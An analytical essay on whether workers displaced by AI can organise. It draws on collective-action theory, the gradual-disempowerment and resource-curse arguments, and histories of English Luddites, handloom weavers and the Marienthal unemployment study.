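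Existing unions could pay for that first stage, especially if their members expect to be displaced next, and so could foundations or a few wealthy former employees. Campaigners can also choose methods that need fewer people. Oliver's example is lobbying Congress for stricter emissions rules instead of persuading millions of people to drive less. For displaced workers, the nearest equivalent may be a class-action lawsuit, which needs only a few named plaintiffs and a law firm willing to wait for its fee. All of these options are open to people with no common employer. But whoever pays tends to choose the demands, so displaced workers could end up with representatives they don't control, as Marx thought the French peasants had.

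Identity changes how people decide whether to take part. Oliver reports that people in movements often reject free-rider reasoning. They credit themselves with the influence the whole group would have if everyone acted as they do, or they take part because that is what people like them do. This would get round the problem Olson describes, but the sense of being able to achieve something together grows among people who know one another. It is also unclear which identity would motivate displaced workers to organise. Most people hope to lose the label "displaced by AI" quickly, whereas someone who has drawn for a living for twenty years may go on thinking of herself as an illustrator long after the commissions stop. Organising by former occupation therefore looks more promising to begin with, although the occupational groups would still have to build a coalition afterwards.

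AI itself might make organising cheaper. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could draft policy proposals and manage campaigns for grassroots groups. In the example, an agent that cut the cost of joining from $100 to $1 would still leave a selfish person 99.5 cents worse off. But a person would now join if they valued a stranger's dollar at a fiftieth of a cent, down from two cents. The benefit may not last, because the other side can use agents too, and legislators may stop counting letters they know software wrote.

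### Structural and associational power

*Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Wright, 2000) defines power as the capacity to realise class interests, and distinguishes two sources of it. *Associational power* comes from forming organisations, mainly unions and parties, but also works councils, workers' seats on company boards and, in some circumstances, community organisations. *Structural power* comes from where workers are in the economy. They have it when labour is scarce, or when a particular group holds a strategic position in a key industry.

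Workers lose their structural power as soon as they lose their jobs, but they can keep their associational power. Wright matched each type of organisation with a place where classes bargain: unions with the labour market, works councils with the firm, and parties with the state. Displaced workers are outside the firm and have little to bargain with in the labour market, so politics is the remaining place where they could use their associational power.

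He also argued that employers can benefit from strong unions. On his "reverse-J" curve, employers do best when workers are disorganised and do worse as unions grow, but past a certain threshold they start to do better again. Strong unions can offer co-operation, help with training, and acceptance of new technology in return for job security. This gives employers a reason to negotiate over AI, which is encouraging for people who still have jobs. People already dismissed have no such co-operation to offer, so any benefit to them would have to come through the unions of those who stayed.

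### What a strike costs when AI can do some of the work

In this hypothetical example, a firm's staff produce $1,000,000 worth of output a day, after the cost of materials, and earn $600,000 a day in total. If they strike, the firm loses the output that AI can't produce. It also loses later business worth half that amount, because disappointed customers go elsewhere, but it saves the strikers' wages. The cost of running the AI is small enough to ignore.

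| Share of strikers' output AI can do | Output lost per day | Later business lost | Wages saved | Net cost to the firm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| 20% | $800,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $250,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $600,000 | a gain of $450,000 |

The strikers give up $600,000 a day in wages however much of the work AI can do. Without AI, each dollar they give up costs the firm $1.50. That falls to $1 when AI can do 20% of the work, 25 cents at 50%, and nothing at 60%. Leverage falls much faster than the share of work left for people because the firm loses less output but still saves the same amount in wages.

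That threshold depends heavily on how much damage an interruption does. If every dollar of lost output cost the firm another three in later business, a strike would hurt until AI could do 85% of the work. Staff at a hospital or a payments company would probably keep their leverage longer than staff at a marketing agency.

A firm in the last row would have little reason to wait for a strike before dismissing people. If it still employs them, that is probably because of a contract, a law, doubts about quality, or inertia. A strike might even prompt it to dismiss them, much as Marx said the spinners' strikes brought in the self-acting mule. So the best time for workers to bargain over AI is while it can do only a small part of their job, but many of them may not yet see the need.

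The table excludes people the firm has already dismissed. They produce none of its output, so they have no labour to withhold, and the firm is already saving their wages. They can still picket, sue, or urge customers to stay away.

### The workers who remain

Automation can also make the remaining workers more powerful. Suppose AI permanently takes over 90% of the work in the same firm, and the firm keeps a tenth of its staff to check the output and approve its release, so nothing ships without them. If they strike, the firm loses the full $1,500,000 a day and saves only $60,000 in wages. Each dollar in wages they give up costs the firm a net $24, compared with $1.50 before AI arrived. Dockworkers have used a similar position for decades.

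But the firm also has a pool of replacements, since the nine-tenths of its workforce that it dismissed know the job and may need the money. Whether the remaining tenth has any power depends partly on whether their former colleagues would take their places. Refusing to do so is the one thing dismissed workers can still withhold, so the workers at the bottleneck have the reason Marx gave for co-operating with the unemployed. They could include their former colleagues in the union, share a strike fund with them, or bargain for their severance.

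Employers also have a strong incentive to automate a bottleneck, and whether they succeed affects wages across the economy. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on what happens if AI replaces most labour, cites a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse by default. In another scenario from the model, the share of tasks that AI can't do falls sharply and then stays constant, and wages drop but later recover.

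Workers with bargaining power also do not always use it. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that scarce AI researchers and engineers had enough of it to help push Google out of a Pentagon project in 2018, but that such resistance seems to have weakened since.

### Whether states and companies will still need people

Two works from 2025 extend the argument from a single firm to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that economies and governments serve people's interests reasonably well. It attributes this partly to deliberate control, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly to dependence on people. Economies need people to do the work, and governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. The paper argues that we tend to overlook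 this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

They then describe how AI could make a government less dependent on its citizens. If AI companies supply most of the tax revenue, the government has less reason to educate its citizens. If machines do the policing, nobody in the security forces can refuse an order, and the rulers needn't worry about angering the population they recruit from. If AI drafts and interprets the law, people may no longer understand it well enough to use it. Unions lose leverage when AI can do their members' work, and consumers lose it because they have less to spend. They stress that these changes reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing politics. Elections might continue but decide less and less. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this.

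Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by looking at oil states. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten those in power. Rentier states, which live off oil or minerals, need their citizens less and often neglect them. Outcomes can still differ widely, as a comparison they borrow from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog shows. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and rulers who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109.

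Eibl and Hertog explain the generosity of oil monarchies partly by the threat of revolt, which suggests that people with no economic value to their rulers can still get a great deal from them. Drago and Laine accept this history but doubt that the threat of revolt would help, because a ruler who gives way can later return to repression and a government with advanced AI could spot a rebellion before it started. They find more hope in Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil and has since saved more than $300,000 per person. *Position (2026)* proposes a "token tax" on AI use and concludes that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. It also overstates the resource curse by naming Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

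This would mean that everyone else becomes as weak as displaced workers. An unemployed copywriter today can appeal to a government that still depends on other people's taxes, but if the argument is right, a later copywriter will appeal to one that depends on a few AI companies. Drago and Laine suggest a rough way to check how close this is. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. On that measure, a rich country that still raises most of its taxes from wages and consumption has not yet reached the situation they describe.

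Critics reply that people keep other forms of power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asserts that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and juries that refuse to convict among the checks people have on the state, although it also says that AI is reorganising labour markets faster than workers can respond. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like similar writers, describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, when major technological changes have repeatedly provoked it. He thinks widespread displacement could produce an organised anti-AI movement, opposed by a bloc of people whose living depends on AI. His historical examples include the Luddites, whose direct impact he concedes was often short-lived, so they are better evidence that people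 will resist than that resistance will succeed.

Retired people are a useful test of the claim that political weight depends on economic usefulness. They can't strike, and most of them no longer earn a wage, but pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich democracies. Retired people vote, they have organisations, and almost everyone expects to be old one day. Displaced workers can also vote and could build organisations, and they may gain similarly broad support if enough people who still have jobs expect to lose them to AI. The comparison is limited because pensions still rest on taxes that working people pay, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when workers no longer provide that revenue.

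Consumption seems a weaker safeguard. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so companies as a group would lose sales if they impoverished their customers. But a company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings in wages and loses only the tiny part of their spending that came back to it. Employers therefore have a free-rider problem of their own. Wright argued that organised workers can help employers solve such problems, and strong unions and left-wing parties did help to keep up demand after the Second World War. Displaced workers could press through politics for similar support for demand. Companies can't be relied on to provide it for them, and Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers.

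The general argument is most convincing about strikes, because workers lose that leverage when they lose their jobs. It is less convincing about votes, at least for the next few elections, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But votes are most useful to people who organise them, so Olson's problem still applies.

### Whether jobs vanish before a class can form

In *Who Should Own the Robots?*, published in The New Republic in July 2026, Paolo Natali argues that AI is producing a class that can't unionise because its members' "roles are eliminated before class identity can form". Earlier concentrations of capital led to the Knights of Labor and the CIO, but Natali says there won't be an equivalent this time. The article mentions a software engineer who now describes the job as "more like an AI manager" and seems proud of the change, and adds that a major American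 technology company got its first certified union only in 2022.

Natali places the CIO, a federation of industrial unions, in the digital revolution, but it dates from 1935 and organised workers in industries such as cars and steel. The engineer is also a poor example of an eliminated role, because the engineer still has a job and could join a union. But the anecdote does show that people can lose much of their craft without feeling that anything has been taken from them.

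Natali also says that knowledge workers tend to see themselves as labour only after losing their jobs. If so, the identity forms only once they have no labour left to withhold. This is more plausible than the claim that it never forms, and it fits the strike example, in which workers lose their leverage well before they lose all their work. It would also mean that displaced professionals could become a political force without ever having had collective power at work. On Andrew's reading of Marx, people become a class through fighting someone, so the identity doesn't need to come first.

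The original claim applies best to people who never get a first job. Drago and Laine expect companies to cut entry-level hiring before they dismiss anyone, and someone who was never hired has had no job in which to form an identity. The claim applies less well to unionised occupations, where workers can bargain over AI before it replaces them.

For everyone else, leverage depends on how quickly they can organise compared with how quickly AI improves. Natali quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February 2026 that coding agents which "basically didn't work before December" could now get through large tasks. Companies take longer than that to reorganise their staff. But a new American union often needs more than a year to negotiate its first contract, so programmers who begin to think of themselves as workers only when the layoffs start will probably be too late for a strike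 to hurt their employers.

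## History: how the English working class formed, 1780–1832

English textile workers were in a similar race two centuries ago. Machines and cheaper methods took over the work of many knitters, cloth finishers and weavers, who failed to protect their trades. But in the same decades, English working people built unions, newspapers and political societies on a scale that frightened the government, and workers from the collapsing trades played a large part. *The Making of the English Working Class* (Thompson, 1963) is the classic account.

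### Class as something that happens

Thompson wrote that class happens when some people, because of experiences they share or have inherited, "feel and articulate the identity of their interests as between themselves", and do so against others whose interests are different and usually opposed. By this definition, people with the same experiences become a class only when they also put a common interest into words and set it against another group's.

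E. P. Thompson thought that people's experiences depend largely on the economic relations they are born into or enter involuntarily. He thought that class consciousness, the way people handle those experiences through their traditions, values, ideas and institutions, could not be predicted. Workers in similar trades tend to respond to similar pressures in understandable ways, but no law guarantees their response.

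Thompson's political reason for denying that class is a thing or a structure was close to Andrew's later warning about intellectuals who decide what workers ought to think. He thought sociologists who disliked Marx made a similar mistake by treating the working class as a component of a well-ordered society and its discontent as a fault to manage.

As a historian, Thompson also saw class as a relationship between people, like love, that takes time. He argued that at any single moment there are only individuals with many different experiences, but that over several decades patterns appear in how those people treat one another, what they believe and the institutions they build.

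This makes the definition hard to apply to recent events. Thompson could say that an English working class had formed because he was looking back from 1963. Generative AI has been spreading for only a few years, so nobody can yet say, by his definition, that displaced workers are a class or that they will never be one. But we can ask what helped the English workers form a class and whether displaced workers have it now.

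### Fifty years of organising

Thompson showed that factory hands were latecomers to the industrial revolution, though Engels had believed they were its first workers and the nucleus of the labour movement. In 1833 Britain had about 213,000 cotton handloom weavers, more than the 191,671 adults in all its textile mills. In many towns shoemakers, saddlers, printers, booksellers, building workers and small tradesmen led the movement. Workers in different trades had little in common at first. Thompson says that the sailors, navvies and typesetters whom their "betters" lumped together as the lower classes might scarcely have understood one another's dialect.

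The London Corresponding Society gave some workers a political organisation. Thomas Hardy, a shoemaker, founded it in 1792 to demand the vote for all men. Membership was unlimited and cost a penny a week, and the society wrote to similar societies in other towns. The government tried Hardy for treason in 1794, but the jury acquitted him. Parliament banned the society in 1799. Manufacturers and professional men were still prominent in the reform movement in 1792, but the French Revolution then alarmed them and they sided with the landowners. This left groups like Hardy's to oppose the war with France alone.

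The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, which banned unions, were part of an alliance between landowners, who wanted to put down political conspiracies, and manufacturers, who wanted to put down wage demands. Manufacturers also persuaded Parliament to drop old laws on apprenticeship, wages and conditions. From then on, a worker who resisted an employer was likely to face the state as well, which is why Thompson thought politics shaped the workers' outlook and institutions as much as the steam engine did.

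An anonymous cotton spinner called employers and workers "two distinct classes of persons" in an address to the public during a Manchester strike in 1818. He said the big masters had agreed since 1802 not to hire anyone who had left another master over wages, and that nearly all the local magistrates came from the same background as the mill owners. He also said that spinners' wives used to earn 8 to 12 shillings a week at home by beating and cleaning raw cotton. A steam-driven machine called a devil now did this work, and the women could only go into the factory for 4 or 5 shillings. Spinners had once been able to work for small masters instead, but the small masters could not afford steam engines and went out of business.

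When peace came in 1815, the agitation resumed on a much larger scale. Thompson counts a handful of radical papers in the 1790s and about twenty after the war. These papers let a weaver in Lancashire and a shoemaker in London read the same account of who was to blame for their troubles. The government prosecuted the publishers, and Richard Carlile and his shop workers spent more than 200 years in prison between them. Thompson noted in *The Free Born Englishman* that by 1816 the authorities could no longer raise a mob to terrorise radicals in London or the industrial districts, where working-class communities now shielded them.

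On 16 August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. The magistrates sent in cavalry, who killed at least fifteen people and injured hundreds. The cavalry included a volunteer force with many local manufacturers and shopkeepers in it, and some Manchester reformers could recognise their employers among the riders. The government congratulated the magistrates and passed laws against large meetings and cheap newspapers. The attack, which radicals called Peterloo, gave reformers all over the country a common enemy.

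Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. Francis Place, a London master tailor, and the MP Joseph Hume steered the repeal quietly through a committee. Place expected unions to fade away once they were legal, but workers went on strike. Parliament tightened the law in 1825, though unions stayed lawful. In the early 1830s, potters fought against payment in goods, textile workers demanded a ten-hour day, and workers of all kinds defended their right to join a union. Thompson stresses that wages were secondary in many of these disputes.

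The last step was the crisis over the vote. In October 1831 the House of Lords rejected a reform bill, and crowds rioted in several towns. In Nottingham they burned down the castle of the Duke of Newcastle, who had reported on the Luddites to the Home Office twenty years earlier. The Act passed in 1832 gave the vote in towns to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. This included much of the middle class but excluded most of the workers who had campaigned beside them. By then workers had unions, friendly societies (mutual insurance clubs), political organisations and newspapers, and a property qualification now separated them from the people above them. The Chartists organised against that qualification a few years later.

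### Stockingers and croppers

The framework knitters, or stockingers, made stockings in the villages around Nottingham, mostly on rented frames. As Randall (2006) explains in *Engines of Mischief*, they objected less to new machinery than to how the hosiers, the merchants who employed them, used wide frames. These had long been used for other goods, but hosiers had begun using them to make flat cloth that could be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. This took less skill, so women and apprentices could do it. Piece rates fell, and the knitters thought that shoddy stockings would ruin the trade's reputation. They also believed that a charter of Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

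In March 1811 knitters broke fifty stocking frames in the village of Arnold, and the hosiers responded by recommending the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement collapsed in the autumn. Knitters began breaking frames again, now in the name of the imaginary Ned Ludd, while also sending delegations and publishing addresses. Some hosiers raised pay by sixpence a pair. The knitters publicly thanked them and listed the firms that had signed, implying that those firms' frames were safe. But nobody could bind the hosiers who refused to sign, and by early 1812 Luddites were breaking nearly a hundred frames a week.

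Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in March 1812. The maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation, and Nottingham's town clerk had warned that informers would refuse to give evidence that might hang a man. The Act and extra troops quietened the district, and the knitters turned to a bill that would regulate their trade. They collected over 10,000 signatures within days. A parliamentary committee heard their case, but the House of Lords rejected what was left of the bill in July. Gravener Henson, the knitters' leader, had thought that only "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning believers in Adam Smith's free markets, stood in the way, but many of the Lords shared those beliefs.

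Yorkshire croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy shears. They had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and the shearing frame threatened to replace them entirely. In 1809 Parliament had repealed the old laws that protected them, so they did not try the addresses and petitions that the knitters had used. From February 1812 men with blackened faces broke shearing frames around Huddersfield, and by early April most small workshops had taken their machines down or had them broken.

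The owners of large mills were much harder to frighten. In April William Cartwright and a few soldiers fought off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month gunmen murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. The government eventually had perhaps 35,000 soldiers and militiamen available in the disturbed counties, and it also used spies. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that the authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. Three were hanged for Horsfall's murder, according to The Victorian Web, and the rest for the attack on Cartwright's mill or related activities.

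In Lancashire and Cheshire, the Luddites attacked power looms. Crowds smashed looms in Stockport and burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170. At Middleton, where the mill's defenders and then troops killed several people, the owners announced that they would stop using their looms. Across the three regions, the Luddites won sixpence a pair from some hosiers, a respite from shearing frames in small workshops, and the closure of two weaving factories, but no lasting limit on any machine.

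The Luddites got support from people whose own jobs were safe. Huddersfield's manufacturers offered 500 guineas for information and Nottingham's corporation had a fund of £2,000, but for months hardly anyone talked. Only two of the seven people killed by troops after the attack at Middleton were cotton workers. The others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Food prices had soared that spring, so the baker and the joiner may have been angry about those as well as the looms.

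Historians disagree about whether any of this was class politics. Thompson thought Luddism was always on the edge of revolution. Randall reports that Malcolm Thomis saw only a deliberate policy of breaking machines, while J. R. Dinwiddy found that trade grievances and radical politics became entangled in the northern counties but not in the East Midlands. Earl Fitzwilliam, the king's representative in the West Riding, was calmer than many officials. In a July 1812 letter, published as *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, he wrote that there were certainly combinations "for mischievous purposes" but that the country was not in the alarming state people supposed. Dinwiddy's position seems the most plausible because it explains why knitters who still hoped Parliament would help kept lobbying, while croppers who had given up on it turned to arms raids and secret oaths.

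In 1812, differences in status between trades still limited solidarity among workers, even though they shared an opponent. When the knitters sent a delegate to London that year, a meeting of the city's artisans rebuked him for presenting knitters as artisans like themselves.

### The weavers

The handloom weavers were by far the largest group, and their story is closer to what freelancers are experiencing now. Most were not dismissed but went on weaving while the price of a piece of cloth fell. Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers* gives an average wage of 21 shillings a week in 1802 and 14 shillings in 1809. The Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers* reports that a weaver in east Lancashire might have earned up to 23 shillings at the start of the century, but only 5 to 8 by 1826. The two sources may not be measuring the same thing, but both show a sharp fall. About 60,000 of the 150,000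 people in east Lancashire were handloom weavers at the time.

Much of the fall in handloom weavers' wages came before power looms were profitable. Inventors had produced power looms in the 1780s, but Randall dates the first one that could weave coarse calico at a profit to about 1811, when the average wage had already dropped by a third. Weaving was easy to learn, new workers kept entering the trade, and war disrupted the export markets. Steam looms were not yet driving wages down in 1809, but they later did.

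*The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, explains that individual weavers made things worse by working longer hours to make up their income, which put more cloth on the market. Small masters in a weak financial position did most of the price-cutting, and many employers would have welcomed a legal minimum because it would have stopped their competitors from undercutting them. Both sides of the trade faced a collective action problem that a law could have solved.

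More than 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage in 1807. After Parliament rejected the idea in 1808, 15,000 weavers met in St George's Fields in Manchester, and the magistrates sent in troops, who killed one of them. The weavers petitioned again the following year, and Hansard records the short debate of 24 February 1809. Davies Giddy asked the House to dismiss the petition out of kindness to the petitioners. He argued that wages must vary with local circumstances, that Robespierre's price controls had been a disaster, and that a minimum would put great numbers of weavers out of work. The Chancellor of the Exchequer agreed with the argument but thought dismissal looked harsh. George Rose said that a committee had already studied the matter at length and found no remedy, although he wondered whether magistrates might set the rates, as they did for silk weavers. The House left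 the petition "to lie on the table", which meant that it did not have to act on it.

Giddy's point about unemployment was serious, since a high minimum wage could have hastened the switch to power looms. But the weavers were losing their livelihoods anyway, and the House did not discuss other ways to help them. Lord Liverpool, prime minister from 1812, held that in such matters Parliament should "leave everything to find its own level".

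Handloom weavers also tried strikes and machine-breaking. *The Industrial Revolution* describes a strike that ended in 1813 with strikers in jail and Parliament abandoning wage regulation. In April 1826, during a depression in which perhaps half or more of east Lancashire's weavers had too little work or none, crowds spent four days destroying power looms. They tried to spare other property and hurt nobody. The Open University interprets this as a message to the government from starving people, and says that the government ignored it. A year later the Select Committee on Emigration, a group of MPs studying whether to help poor people leave the country, described the change from hand to power looms as gradual but certain. Supporters of a minimum wage tried again in 1835 and failed. Handloom weaving did disappear, though historians now think it lasted longer than Thompson believed, and they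 dispute his view that hardship killed many weavers early.

The weavers passed the first test because they shared a trade, falling prices and largely the same opponents. They also passed the second, since few groups of displaced workers have petitioned, struck and met in such numbers. They failed the third because employers could find other weavers or buy power looms, and MPs did not depend on their votes.

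### How far the movement rested on people in work

Almost everyone in this history had work, though often for too little pay. The unemployed appear mostly as part of crowds during slumps, and had no lasting organisations of their own. The core of the movement consisted of artisans with a trade and some independence, and outworkers such as weavers and stockingers, who provided many of its members. Thompson found that from 1817 outworkers in the north and Midlands were as prominent as factory hands in every radical campaign.

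Organised workers won real increases in wages during the burst of union activity between 1832 and 1834, before employers and the government broke many of the unions. By the 1830s mill owners were also softening their methods because they needed a stable and experienced workforce. Thompson points out that employers in the overcrowded outwork trades had no such need, because there were always more people looking for work. The weavers therefore helped to build a movement whose gains went mainly to workers with more structural power. Displaced workers who join a larger coalition over AI could end up in the same position unless its demands include something specific for them.

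These groups kept thinking about the economy after their defeat. In 1817 the framework knitters of Leicester passed resolutions arguing that low wages reduced the demand for everyone's goods, and that cutting pay to undersell foreigners would "gain one customer abroad, and lose two at home". Their argument was a crude version of the one that companies will suffer if automation impoverishes their customers.

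Thompson also held that average living standards rose slightly between 1790 and 1840, but that workers experienced those decades as a catastrophe. He saw no contradiction, because average living standards reflect little of insecurity, lost independence or longer hours. A weaver on the edge of starvation still thought himself superior to a well-fed household servant. Workers displaced by AI may likewise have reason to organise even if AI makes their country richer on average.

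### What the critics say

G. A. Cohen objected more to Thompson's definition of class than to his history. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) he argued that Thompson had confused what puts people in a class with what they come to think. A theorist can say that property relations decide people's class without claiming that they mechanically decide people's beliefs, so Thompson's fear of theorists who tell workers what to believe is no reason to give up a structural definition. Cohen's logic seems right, because Thompson himself said that economic relations largely determine the experience of class, which means workers must share a position before anybody puts it into words.

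Levine thinks the definition also does practical harm. If a class is whatever its members take it to be, historians cannot ask how well workers understood their circumstances or explain why racism or sexism weakened a labour movement, and activists can only endorse what workers already believe. This criticism is fair to some sentences in the preface but less fair to the book as a whole. Thompson conceded that the Luddites' conspiracies may have been foolhardy and their hostility to industry backward-looking, but he refused to treat this as a reason to forget the Luddites.

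Ellen Meiksins Wood, a Marxist political theorist, replied to critics such as Cohen that Thompson had never abandoned structure. On her reading, economic relations put people into antagonistic situations and continue to exert pressure on them. People then fight over particular grievances, and class consciousness grows out of those fights. She called this a "structured process". Daniel Cunningham largely accepts her interpretation and finds the process in Thompson's English history, where workers moved from defending old institutions to demanding reforms, created their own ways of educating one another, and developed a culture in which they recognised their opponents. He also sees a tension between this interpretation and Thompson's frequent claim that lived experience is too varied and unpredictable for any theory to capture.

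Wood's version is the most useful for AI because it allows that a shared position matters without assuming that the people in it already form a class. It is also close to Andrew's reading of Marx. Much of Wood's remaining disagreement with Cohen is over which stage of the process to call "class", and the three tests don't depend on the answer.

Reviewing Thompson's book in 1965, the economic historians R. Currie and R. M. Hartwell accused him of reading the sources selectively and of building a working class out of his own theory and imagination. The charge is serious because the people who wrote radical pamphlets and spies' reports had reasons to exaggerate. Thompson admitted that the spinner's address of 1818 was partisan, but argued that the workers' sense of grievance was itself a fact. The 130,000 signatures and the silence in Nottingham despite the offer of reward money are better evidence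 of widespread feeling than any pamphlet. But they show loyalty to a trade or a district, and are weaker evidence that a Nottingham knitter felt united with a London printer.

Gareth Stedman Jones argued in *Languages of Class* (1983) that the Chartists, like the radicals before them, mainly blamed their troubles on a corrupt state controlled by the propertied, rather than on exploitation by employers. In his account, Chartism declined after governments passed reforms in the 1840s that looked less selfish, which made this diagnosis less convincing. Critics answered that he relied too heavily on national speeches and newspapers and neglected what people said in local disputes. The spinner of 1818 blamed both the mill owners and the magistrates, which suggests that workers could hold the two ideas together. Stedman Jones's argument matters for workers displaced by AI because they may blame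 the employer, the developer or the government, and each choice leads to a different movement.

Joan Scott found that Thompson presented class as universal while writing about it as male. In the preface, Thompson calls the book a biography of the working class from adolescence to early manhood, as History Workshop's *The Making of the English Working Class Fifty Years On* (2012) notes. Other critics have objected that the book leaves out race and the British Empire. The American historian Alice Kessler-Harris accepts Scott's criticism but argues that Thompson made the problem easier to correct. Because he looked for class in families, communities and customs as well as workplaces, later historians could no longer treat women as marginal to it.

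This is more than a question of wording, because men could defend their trade and exclude the women in it at the same time, as the Luddites show. In Nottinghamshire they broke some frames because women worked them, and knitters objected to wide frames partly because women and apprentices used them to do a man's job for less pay. No similar movement defended the spinners' wives who lost their cotton-cleaning work to a machine called the devil.

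Craig Calhoun argued in *The Question of Class Struggle* (1982) that Thompson had mistaken communities for a class. The most radical people, in Calhoun's account, were artisans and outworkers who had old crafts to protect and strong local ties that made it possible to act together. Their aims made them dangerous because industrial capitalism could not give them back their old way of life, whereas factory workers could settle for better wages and hours. Calhoun called the earlier movement "reactionary radicalism". His account agrees with Thompson's finding about who led the movement, and it may explain why displaced groups were so militant and won so little.

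But Calhoun's argument makes traditional communities sound like something a group either has or lacks. New groups can learn established customs if people nearby can teach them. Randall describes Lancashire cotton workers, many of them recent arrivals in fast-growing towns, who quickly acquired ideas about customary rights and built some of the best-organised unions in the country.

### The conditions, then and now

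English weavers and stockingers mostly worked in their own homes or in small workshops, not in the factories that Marx stressed. But they lived in the same villages, bought bread at the same prices and knew who had taken work below the agreed rate. Neighbours in other trades kept their secrets. Some workers displaced by AI also live near one another, such as laid-off programmers in a city dominated by technology companies. Freelancers and graduates looking for a first job seldom have such neighbours. Online groups can replace some of the contact, but probably not much of the protection that neighbours gave.

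They also had older institutions to build on, including craft societies, friendly societies, chapels and a tradition of political argument. Workers displaced by AI have existing unions with far more money and legal protection than anything a cropper could join, but many of the occupations most exposed to AI have little experience of unions. The example of Randall's cotton workers suggests that people can overcome this inexperience if a union takes them in.

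Time is the condition that workers displaced by AI most obviously lack. Forty years separated the founding of the London Corresponding Society from the Reform Act, and weavers had more than two decades between the first power looms and the first profitable ones. Programmers have had months, if Karpathy is right about coding agents. News and money also travel much faster now, so organising need not take forty years, but trust between a translator and a call-centre worker will form more slowly than companies release new software.

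Exclusion from the vote did a great deal to unite the English movement. Weavers, printers and spinners who wanted different things from their employers could all demand the same reform of Parliament. Most displaced workers in rich democracies can already vote, so they could threaten the seat of an MP who ignored their petition, which the petitioners of 1809 could not do. But having the vote also deprives them of the one demand that everybody in the English movement shared, and leaves them to divide between existing parties.

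Many people affected by AI, however, are still in a position like the weavers'. An illustrator in Brazil or a call-centre worker in the Philippines may lose their income because of a model built in California, but they cannot vote for the government with the most authority over the company that built it.

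## History: movements of the unemployed and bargains over machines since 1920

The knitters and weavers of the last section fought while they still had some work. Two kinds of case since 1920 come closer to the situation of people displaced by AI. In Austria, Britain, the United States and Argentina, many people who had already lost their jobs organised. On the American docks, workers who still had jobs bargained over machines that were likely to replace them. Most of the unemployed had lost their jobs to slumps, closures and privatisation, so their history is better evidence of how people organise without a job than of how they resist a technology.

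### A village without work

Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, grew up around a textile mill that closed at the start of the Depression. Austrian socialists disagreed about whether long unemployment would make workers revolutionary or apathetic, and Otto Bauer, the leader of the Social Democratic Party, suggested studying the village to find out. A team under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld worked there from November 1931 to May 1932 (University of Graz, *The Marienthal Study*). Clavey (2021), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, traces the study to the distinctive Marxism of interwar Austria.

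The researchers handed out clothing, ran a sewing class and held medical consultations without presenting themselves as researchers, as Lazarsfeld (1932) explained in *An unemployed village*. They also sent students to act as officials in the local political groups, and so took part in the politics they were measuring. They checked what people told them against other evidence. Migrant Knowledge (2020) lists files on 478 families, 62 life histories, and time sheets from 80 people. Near the end of the study, someone noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so the team hid and timed them with a stopwatch.

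The village had been lively, with a theatre club, a workers' library and a strong Social Democratic Party. After the closure about one family in five had a member in regular work, and the unemployed lived on roughly a quarter of normal wages. They had plenty of time for politics and reading. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal* (1933), recorded what happened instead:

| Activity | Period | Change |
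|---|---|---|
| German nationalist glee club, members | 1927–31 | −62% |
| *Arbeiterzeitung* (the party's serious daily), subscriptions | 1927–30 | −60% |
| German nationalist athletic club, members | 1927–31 | −52% |
| Workers' library, loans | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Social Democratic Party, members | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Workers' cycling club, members | 1927–31 | none |
| Social Democratic cremation society, members | 1927–31 | +19% |

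Cost explains little of the decline. The library had stopped charging, the party had cut its fee for unemployed members to almost nothing, and the *Arbeiterzeitung* cost them less than the party's lighter paper, which lost only 27% of its subscribers. The glee club is a special case, because most of its members were office staff who moved away. The organisations that kept their members offered practical benefits, as Olson's theory of selective incentives would predict. Cyclists got legally required insurance, and the cremation society paid for funerals.

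People's political views had not changed. The Social Democrats won 80% of the vote in 1929 and 1930, and 79% in 1932, though voting was compulsory and so took no initiative. Almost everyone in Marienthal was in the same position, and most already voted for a workers' party, but losing their work made them do less together. They also turned on one another a little. Anonymous reports of neighbours working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and nearly all the additional reports were unfounded.

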